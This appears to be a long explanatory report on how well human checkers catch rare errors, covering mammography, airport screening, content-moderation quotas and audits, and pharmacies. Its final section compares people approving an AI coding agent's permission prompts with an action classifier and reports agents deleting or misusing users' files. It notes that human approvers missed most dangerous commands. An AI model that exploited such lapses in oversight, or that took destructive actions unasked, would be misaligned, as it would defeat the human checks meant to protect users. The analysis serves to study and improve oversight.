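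The usual definition of the decrement also combines two different changes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a decrease in sensitivity (fewer catches) or an increase in specificity (fewer false alarms). A higher decision threshold alone could reduce both catches and false alarms, with no loss of d′.

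### A million mammograms

The best test outside the laboratory comes from the English breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers work through batches of about 35 women, usually in the same order. If their vigilance falls during a batch, the women at the end get two inattentive readers. Reversing the order for one reader would give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader, and the pair should find more cancers.

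Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this on 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out the improvement the researchers had planned for, one extra cancer per 2,000 women. At most centres the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed that decision.

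A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial provided little evidence about longer sessions. In the 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to track individual readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate a catch rate. As a session went on, readers' time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2% by the 200th woman. Readers didn't detect significantly fewer cancers, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that there was no vigilance decrement.

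Their numbers don't quite rule one out. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five more women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 women, the odds would fall by about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Over 200 women, they could fall by as much as 21%.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a 5% fall in cancers detected over the first 100 women and a 19% fall in false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this study as partly conflicting with theirs, but the English estimate over the first 100 women is almost the same. The main difference is that the Norwegian result was statistically significant.

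A change in the decision threshold could produce this whole pattern. In the first session of the day, English readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women among the first 30 cases and 3.5% among cases 91 to 200. On the standard bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations towards not recalling women. If d′ stays the same, a reader who began by catching 80% of the cancers would now catch 76%, a relative fall of 5%. This rough calculation shows that a threshold shift alone could cause a small drop in the number of cancers caught. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour this explanation, and they found no corresponding change in d′.

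After a break of 20 minutes or more, readers recalled more women again, though not as many as at first. The researchers recommend letting readers work through several batches without interruption if they wish, because this reduces false alarms. By the calculation above, readers who returned to the threshold they used when fresh would find about 4 more cancers per 10,000 women and raise about 120 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a false alarm.

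Readers could also stop when they liked, so these results may not apply to people who have to keep going. Time of day made little difference to detection. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a related analysis in which women whose mammograms were read in the evening were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled, with no significant difference in cancers found.

### Airport screeners and the 20-minute rule

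European regulations limit airport officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, apparently because of laboratory research on vigilance. Airports have unusually good data on whether the limit is needed, because their software projects images of guns, bombs and other threats onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the officer notices. This routine seeding gives a catch rate.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes an 18-week study that used these projected threats at an international airport, where officers screened bags from a remote room. In the study, 22 officers could continue for up to an hour, while 19 others rotated after about 20 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of the threats. The longer sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the study is better evidence that detection holds up for half an hour than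 for a full hour.

Officers' catch rate held steady when they cleared bags at a low or average pace, but at a high pace it fell as the session went on, a decline hidden by the averages. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez, who studied officers at another airport. Among those handling more than 5.4 bags a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled.

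The underload account predicts the opposite, that quiet periods would be the worst. The overload account fits the results better, but it doesn't explain why officers also got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues prefer a third account, in which people save effort without quite meaning to, by looking for less time and letting more through. However, they measured workload as bags cleared per minute, and an officer who rushes will have a high rate and may miss more threats even if the queue is no longer than usual.

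In an earlier experiment, officers screened simulated bags for an hour, and those who got breaks did not do measurably better than those who got none (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019, *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*). In the airport study, differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catches as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from finding out which officers miss threats than from changing session length.

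Verifiers who set their own pace can still catch fewer errors as they go on. People approving an AI agent's permission prompts also chose how long to look, and they caught fewer dangerous commands after about 50 prompts.

### Steady work that may not be good work

Workers doing small online tasks seem to maintain the quality of their work for months. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who checked question-and-answer pairs about pictures. Each task contained 50 pairs and took about three minutes, or 3.6 seconds per pair. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, agreement with the majority vote was 88.1% at the start of their time on the job and 89.0% at the end.

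This is good evidence against a gradual collapse, but it doesn't show that the workers kept catching errors. By majority vote, about 88% of the pairs written by long-term workers were correct. If the other pairs were similar, someone who approved everything would also have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time. The workers can't all have been approving everything, because the majority decisions matched the researchers' own judgement in 98% of a sample. But an individual could have stopped reading halfway through and started approving everything without their agreement rate changing much.

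Hata and colleagues also averaged over each worker's whole time on the job, which would hide any decline that developed during a sitting and disappeared by the next day. And the workers could leave whenever they got bored, unlike a moderator on an eight-hour shift.

### Why rested people miss rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people can miss targets simply because they are rare. When volunteers searched simulated baggage X-rays, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In this kind of experiment, the image stays up until the person answers, so a target can't appear and vanish during a lapse of attention, as it could on Mackworth's clock. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained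 people can miss 40% or more of them.

Signal detection theory explains why a sensible, wide-awake person would do this. In the queue of 10,000 items, the most accurate threshold was so high that nine errors in ten got through. A formula shows how this threshold depends on the base rate. Let p be the base rate, and measure suspicion in standard deviations from the peak for sound items. The most accurate threshold is

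threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

When half the items contain an error, the second term is zero and the threshold lies midway between the two peaks. As errors become rarer, the second term grows, so the verifier needs stronger evidence before stopping an item. The results below are for the sharp-eyed verifier from the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.

| Share of items with an error | Errors caught | Sound items stopped |
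|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The verifier can tell errors from sound items equally well in every row. Only the threshold for flagging an item changes, because the verifier has learned how rare errors are.

Real people don't shift this far. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say that miss rates typically rise from about 10% to 30–40% when researchers make targets rare. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, they found a large shift in the threshold but no reliable change in d′, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The threshold shifts the other way when targets are very common. People raised too many false alarms in a baggage experiment with targets in 98% of the images, according to an abstract that Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*.

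People also give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. So a searcher has two thresholds, one for how suspicious an object must look and another for how long to keep looking. A verifier can miss an error by judging it to be fine or by moving on before seeing it.

The laboratory figures may exaggerate how much the threshold shifts at work. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, and most verifiers never get this feedback. The feedback is mostly "correct, nothing there", which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results may have gone unpublished.

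Without feedback, the effect can reverse when people sort items into a vague category. When clear examples become rare, they start to include milder ones. A moderator who sees few abusive posts might therefore become stricter about rude ones, while a pharmacist looking for a wrong pill has less room to change what counts as wrong.

### The same cancers, found and missed

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal queue of 14 hospital radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases contained cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, where half contained cancer.

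| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinic queue | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed two and a half times as many of the same cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so if long sessions were the main problem, the radiologists should have missed more cancers there.

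Rarity wasn't the only difference, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. The false alarm rates also suggest that the threshold explains only part of the gap in misses. If d′ had stayed at its clinic value of about 1.4, raising the false alarm rate from 20% to 27% would have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, not to the laboratory's 12%. In the laboratory, d′ was about 1.8, so the radiologists seem to have distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better there, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly. The false alarm rates are based on only 50 normal cases, so they are too uncertain to show how much of the gap each cause explains.

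Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation was the cause, since radiologists should care more about patients than about a test. But radiologists in a clinic also face interruptions and have other patients waiting, and the study couldn't separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of rarity.

### What a break can't change

A rest can help a verifier who is short of sleep, and it may help one who has been working fast for half an hour, but it doesn't change the base rate of errors. A pharmacist back from lunch still knows that nearly every order in the queue is fine, and still needs strong evidence to hold one up. The English mammogram readers recalled more women after a break, but a rested reader who expects about one cancer in a hundred cases already has a high threshold for recall, and they only returned to that threshold.

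*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view. In the experiment, 60 people searched for a coloured T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, rarity explained little more. If that is right, verifiers miss rare errors partly because long runs of sound items are boring, and breaks or more varied work might help after all.

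The experiment can't establish that mind wandering caused the misses, because researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream. Those who were sleepy or careless may have both wandered and missed more. Mind wandering should also lower d′, since a person who isn't looking can only guess or approve by default, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′ when targets were rare. Their confidence interval leaves room for a modest one. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. The T was also easy to spot, and people often found it even while thinking about something else, which a verifier could hardly count on with a subtle dosing error.

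## What happens when verifiers work to quotas and accuracy targets?

Content moderators usually have to meet both a quota, which is a throughput that the employer requires or rewards, and an accuracy target, which is supposed to stop them from rushing. Interviews suggest that some moderators meet the quota by choosing whichever decision is quickest. The accuracy target does little to prevent this, because it measures how often a moderator agrees with an auditor, and most of the posts they agree on are easy. Nobody seems to have measured how many more violations moderators miss because of a quota.

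### From flag to appeal

Once a user or an algorithm has flagged a post, software decides how soon a moderator sees it. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the order depends on how serious the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. An auditor may later re-check the moderator's decision as part of a sample. A user who disagrees can appeal to the platform. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also lets users take the dispute to an independent body.

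In the first half of 2025, software made 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU (81%) without a moderator. Almost all spam removals were automatic, but people were involved in 85% of removals for bullying and 89% of those for violence and incitement. Whether a post is bullying or a joke depends on context, so moderators get many of the posts that are hardest to judge quickly.

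According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item within a given area of moderation, unless the law requires human review, and human work has shifted to sampling those decisions to estimate how many were right. If so, the weaknesses of auditing matter even more than they did when moderators made most of the decisions.

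### Nineteen seconds a post

Reviewing 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift leaves the moderators in India 19 seconds per item with no breaks, or 17 seconds with an hour off. Their 95% accuracy target would allow 75 wrong decisions a day.

Other moderators have reported lighter workloads and stricter targets. In Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*, former YouTube moderators, some of whom had sued the company, said they had to review 100 to 300 items a day with an expected error rate of 2% to 5%. In an eight-hour day, that leaves one and a half to five minutes per item. Facebook moderators could make only four or five mistakes a month, a 2% failure rate, according to a VICE News report summarised by the online magazine Input.

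*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) collects more such figures, with daily quotas ranging from 100 to 1,000 items. Most come from journalists and workers rather than from platforms, and they are not always consistent. On one platform, moderators reportedly had to process a ticket every 55 seconds and complete 500 to 1,000 per shift. At that pace, 500 tickets take nearly eight hours and 1,000 take more than fifteen. On another, they had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, which would take less than four hours. These figures are good evidence that quotas exist and that some are demanding, but they don't establish exactly how long moderators spend on each post.

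### Choosing the quickest decision

Chatterjee and colleagues give the best account of how quotas affect decisions. They interviewed 16 people and watched some of them work over a shared screen.

One moderator, who worked on audio for an Indian platform, could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but reducing a post's visibility, known as de-ranking, took four. She told Chatterjee and colleagues that she would never recommend de-ranking because it took too long. They saw her skip posts that software had flagged for de-ranking, such as impersonations, which then often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were also more likely to remove a post when de-ranking would have been the right response, according to the University of Queensland. The two extra steps could therefore lead moderators either to miss a violation or to punish it too severely.

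Another moderator had instructions to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile. The researchers watched her remove those words without considering how the user had meant them. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although her supervisor had more or less ordered it. If a moderator only carries out the software's suggestions, the platform isn't getting the human check it pays for.

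Moderators also condensed long rulebooks into short private lists of clear violations that they could apply quickly. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the resulting decisions as "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that moderators look for an answer that seems reasonable rather than one that matches how they treated similar posts. The lists are a sensible way to handle 1,500 posts a day, but moderators will probably miss violations that aren't on them.

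These observations show that moderators under quotas take shortcuts and that some shortcuts lead to wrong decisions, but not how often. Sixteen people can't represent a global workforce, the researchers had no comparison group of moderators doing the same job without a quota, and no one re-checked a sample of decisions to count the errors. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how working conditions affect decisions.

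Moderators might take some of these shortcuts even without a quota. People generally prefer two clicks to four, and a moderator might follow highlighted words because the software is usually right. The quota makes both shortcuts more tempting, and the experiment in which radiologists read at double speed makes it plausible that hurrying causes misses. But nobody seems to have published a controlled test, which would have to give similar moderators the same posts under different quotas.

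### What an accuracy score measures

An accuracy target could in principle balance the quota, since a moderator who rushes would make more mistakes and lose points. Whether it works depends on how the employer finds the mistakes.

Input reports that Facebook's auditors were other moderators with above-average scores. Every month they reviewed a sample of each moderator's decisions and could deduct points for the ones they thought were wrong, so the score was the share of sampled decisions on which the auditor and the moderator agreed. Both worked from the same rulebook, which didn't cover every situation and changed constantly.

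If four or five mistakes amount to 2%, the auditors checked about 200 to 250 decisions a month, which is a small sample for judging a person. With 225 audited decisions and a limit of five mistakes, a moderator whose true error rate was exactly 2% would fail by chance in about 30% of months, and one whose true rate was 3% would pass in about a third of months.

A larger sample would reduce the role of luck, but the score would still depend mostly on easy posts. Suppose an auditor checks two moderators' decisions on the same 1,000 posts. Of these, 800 are plainly harmless, 180 plainly break the rules, and 20 are threats in coded language that only an attentive reader would recognise. Each moderator makes four careless mistakes on the harmless posts and gets all the plain violations right, but the first catches only 4 of the 20 coded threats, while the second catches all of them.

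| | Coded threats caught | Score from a perfect auditor | Score from an auditor who recognises half the threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | 4 of 20 | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Second moderator | 20 of 20 | 99.6% | 98.6% |

With a perfect auditor, the first moderator scores 98%, which meets even Facebook's target, while missing 80% of the coded threats. Her overall catch rate also looks fine, at 92%, because the 180 plain violations outnumber the coded threats.

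The result is worse in the last column, which assumes that the auditor recognises ten of the threats, including the four that the first moderator caught. When the auditor and a moderator both overlook a threat, it counts as a correct decision, so the first moderator's score rises to 99%. The second moderator loses a point for each of the ten threats that she recognised and the auditor didn't, so she now scores lower than the first moderator, who missed 16.

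Agarwal and colleagues raise the same problem with platform-wide quality figures. The people who audit decisions share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure, so they can't see errors that come from the rulebook. An appeal to the platform doesn't fully solve this, because the second reviewer has usually had the same training.

### Guessing what the auditor will say

If pay or continued employment depends on the score, a moderator has a reason to predict the auditor's answer instead of giving their own. The two can differ a lot. Let p be the moderator's estimate of the chance that a post really breaks the rules, and q the chance that the auditor would say so. To get the best score, the moderator should remove the post when

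q > 1/2

To do the least harm, the moderator should remove it when

p > (harm of a wrong removal) / (harm of a wrong removal + harm of a miss)

If leaving up a real threat does ten times as much harm as removing a joke, a moderator should remove a post when the chance that it is a real threat is above one in eleven, or 9%. If she puts the chance at 30%, she should clearly remove it. But if she expects an auditor to read the words literally, with only a 20% chance of calling the post a threat, leaving it up gives her an 80% chance of being marked correct. Every disagreement with the auditor lowers her accuracy score by the same amount, so her score gives her no reason to consider how much harm each mistake would do.

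It is hard to know how many moderators think this way. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites moderators' complaint that "constant measurement for accuracy is as pressurizing as a quota". This is testimony about stress rather than a measurement of accuracy, but it suggests that moderators pay attention to what the auditors want.

Evidence on whether audits improve decisions is scarce too. The best test comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The Board randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review, so researchers could compare those cases with the rest. Agarwal and colleagues cite the main finding that the review had no appreciable effect on how often higher courts sent cases back. Legal opinions take far longer than moderation decisions, so the result may not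 carry over. But it is a reason not to assume that an audit programme improves decisions just because it produces a score.

### What platforms say about their own mistakes

In January 2025, Meta said that it had been removing too many harmless posts. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind this admission, that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content every day that month.

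Meta then kept looking for illegal and very serious violations, but relied more on someone reporting the post first for less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis. By the third quarter, mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. The same report puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

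About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, not much better than the one or two in ten in December 2024. Mistakes could still have fallen by 90% if Meta removed far fewer posts. If the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 10%, for example, removals would have had to fall by 85%. That is a very large drop, so the figures may also cover different kinds of removals. Meta's headline figure, that fewer than 0.1% of posts were removed by mistake, looks much better than one in ten because it is a share of all posts, not of removals.

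None of these figures measures the share of violations caught. A platform that waits for users to report a violation will raise fewer false alarms, but it will probably also miss more violations. In signal detection terms, Meta seems to have raised its threshold, so the fall in mistakes doesn't show that anyone got better at telling violations from harmless posts. Particle.news also mentions a rise in the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity, though Meta had attributed an earlier apparent rise on Instagram to improvements it had made. The published figures don't separate moderators' mistakes from software errors, so they can't show the effect of quotas.

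### Error rates in the European reports

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation systems, but not of their human moderators. The reports on the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports for eight platforms. Four of the results show that accuracy is a poor guide to missed violations, even when a company also reports its catch rate.

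| Automated system | Accuracy | Share of removals that were right | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

Facebook's system has almost perfect accuracy but misses nearly half the violations, while Snapchat's has the lowest accuracy of the eight platforms but one of the highest catch rates. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same items, about 1.1% of them broke the rules, so a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

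These figures call for caution because the platforms calculated them themselves, probably in different ways. Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret YouTube's catch rate, since its system for advertisements reportedly caught 99.96%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts. If 94% of its removals were correct and it caught 95% of violations, its accuracy would be at least about 89%, not 84%.

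The law also doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could count every decision as accurate unless a user successfully complained about it. The company could then raise its measured accuracy by rejecting more complaints.

### What appeals can prove

Appeals provide a partial check on these figures. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Act came into force, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate across all decisions may differ, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many who could win never appeal.

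The count of reversals is more useful than the percentage. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the number of reversed removals sets a minimum for the number of wrongful ones, however few people appeal. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so a platform that had promised no more than 3% has missed its target. This assumes that the reversals corrected real errors, but the platform would still have missed its target even if a third of them were goodwill gestures or mistakes.

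The same reasoning sets a maximum for the catch rate. Suppose the platform correctly removed a million posts on first review and left up 140,000 violations that it removed only after a further report. Its catch rate on first review was then at most 88% (1,000,000 out of 1,140,000). The true rate could be much lower, since not every violation gets reported. These limits can show only that a platform did badly. Agarwal and colleagues did not test any of this on real records, and the Act doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so there is usually no target to compare the limits with.

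Independent reviewers disagree with platforms even more often. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes under the Act, reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it overturned 52% of platforms' decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up. It overturned 70% (1,006 of 1,433) of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech.

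The cases about posts left up are especially useful because most other records reveal only wrongful removals. But they include only disputes that somebody chose to pursue, so 63% isn't a miss rate. The Centre also ruled for the user by default in 7,378 other cases, mostly because a platform didn't supply the content. Including those would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but they show only that the platform didn't cooperate. The report also doesn't separate original decisions made by moderators who had 19 seconds from those made by software.

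### Quotas in chain pharmacies

In 2020, The New York Times reported similar complaints from pharmacists at several large American chains, who blamed understaffing and performance targets for dangerous mistakes. The targets included vaccinations and calls to patients as well as the number of prescriptions. A pharmacist who is behind on these targets has less time to check each bottle.

California responded with Senate Bill 362, which the governor signed in 2021 and which took effect in January 2022. It prohibits pharmacy chains with at least 75 stores in the state from setting quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence. This includes quotas for prescriptions filled, services to patients and revenue. Chains may still assess the quality of a pharmacist's work by other means.

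Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether errors fell. Even a good one would struggle to find a baseline, because California didn't require community pharmacies to report errors to an outside body until a later law, passed in 2023. Those reports, like any error log, will include only errors that somebody noticed.

A more basic reason to doubt that the ban had a large effect is that it removes an explicit target without reducing the workload. A pharmacist working alone with 300 prescriptions to fill before closing has to work at the same pace with or without a quota. The ban would help most in stores where pharmacists had enough time to check properly but hurried to meet the target.

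The closest controlled evidence is the simulated pharmacy experiment, in which a faster pace made volunteers only modestly worse at finding errors. But the volunteers couldn't lose a job by falling behind, so they had less reason than verifiers working to a quota to approve a prescription they hadn't properly checked.

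## How well do people catch dangerous actions by AI agents?

In an experiment with 1,053 testers, people approving an AI agent's actions caught about one dangerous command in seven, while an action classifier blocked nearly nine in ten. Anthropic makes the classifier and ran the experiment. The testers had nothing to lose from a bad approval, so developers may well do better on their own systems. In a smaller independent study, people caught a larger share of the hidden errors but still missed most of them, and usually felt confident when they missed one. Pharmacists were much better at catching the mistakes of pill-checking software, perhaps because the software was often wrong and they found out each time it was.

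### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for the experiment, which it published in August 2026. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

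The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many sessions, chance can't explain the gap, and the testers' true catch rate is probably between 12% and 16%.

Testers were also less likely to catch a dangerous command later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop was much steeper than among mammogram readers, whose catch rate barely changed over 100 cases. The prevalence effect may partly explain it, since the later testers had already seen at least 50 harmless prompts in a row. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

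### Not seeing the danger, or not looking?

Without a false alarm rate for the testers, we can only illustrate what their d′ might be, using Anthropic's figure from ordinary use, where people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers also refused 3% of safe commands, then

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

The pharmacists who checked photographs of pills had a d′ of about 2.5. With a d′ of 0.8, the testers could have matched the classifier's catch rate only by refusing about two-thirds of the safe commands, which would make the agent almost useless. The estimate of 0.8 depends heavily on the borrowed false alarm rate. A rate of 1% would give a d′ of 1.2, and a rate of 10% would give 0.2.

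A d′ this low more likely means that most testers weren't reading the commands, which were so clearly dangerous that a tester who read one should usually have noticed. If one tester in seven read the prompt and refused it while the other six approved it without reading, the catch rate would be about 14%. Training testers to recognise dangerous commands would then help little, because most of them weren't reading the commands at all.

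The fall in catches over a session is just as hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. If the testers kept refusing 3% of safe commands, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, as it would if they had stopped reading. But if they became more reluctant to refuse anything, and their refusals of safe commands dropped from 3% to 0.5%, catches would have fallen by the same amount with no change in d′.

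### What people caught that the classifier missed

Some companies might put a person behind the classifier, hoping to combine the strengths of both. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
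| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Adding the same people as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

They also did worse on these commands, which most needed a human check, than on the rest. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it did not. At the same rate, they would have refused about 16 or 17, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the people and the classifier.

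The experiment is only a rough guide to what a person behind a classifier would do. The testers answered every prompt, and someone who saw fewer might read them more carefully, or might assume the classifier had already caught anything serious. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few kinds, the 116 that got past the classifier may be mostly repeats of one or two of them, and the 5% would be weak evidence about other kinds of danger.

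The table also shows that the testers approved 85% of the commands the classifier blocked (800 of 937), which is relevant to whether people should be able to overrule it. In auto mode, where the classifier replaces permission prompts, the agent sometimes asks the user for approval after a block. Users who know that a command was just blocked would probably check more carefully than the testers, who had no such warning, but the experiment didn't test this.

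### Would developers do better on their own systems?

The testers had no stake in the code and didn't know the project well enough to judge what a deletion would destroy. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than most real ones. The lack of a personal stake probably matters more, though no published experiment has measured its effect.

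Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands on their own systems, their catch rate would be 41%, less than half of the classifier's. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The classifier's 89% also calls for some caution, because the company tested its own product and reported the result in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The company doesn't explain in the article how the experimenters chose the commands. The classifier works from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, and it would do especially well on commands that match the list. The trial has no false alarm rate for the classifier either. But in an earlier test,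 described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

### What people do in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. How closely users check the agent therefore depends heavily on what it asks them to approve. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since the user may prefer another approach, but users who reject this many plans are evidently reading at least some of them.

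Plans are easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much more information. Plans also arrive less often, and users who regularly find something to change in them have a reason to keep reading. Salerno and colleagues warn that users who repeatedly approve prompts may be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust in the agent.

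A catch rate for permission prompts leaves out the many actions that agents take without asking the user. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about some kind of command. Of the 290 reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved a failure of user review, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

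Developers might be skipping the prompts because they check the agent's work in other ways. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. However, reviewing the results can't replace checking the actions, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the code it hands over.

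Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review an AI agent's code and approve its actions. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

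Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approving actions either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

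The survey can't provide a catch rate, because it measures what people say they do rather than what they miss. Approving actions without a close look may be sensible if those actions are nearly always harmless. But only 20% of the developers said they log or audit the agent's actions, so many of the others would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

### Were manually approved sessions more harmful?

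In May and June 2026, Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

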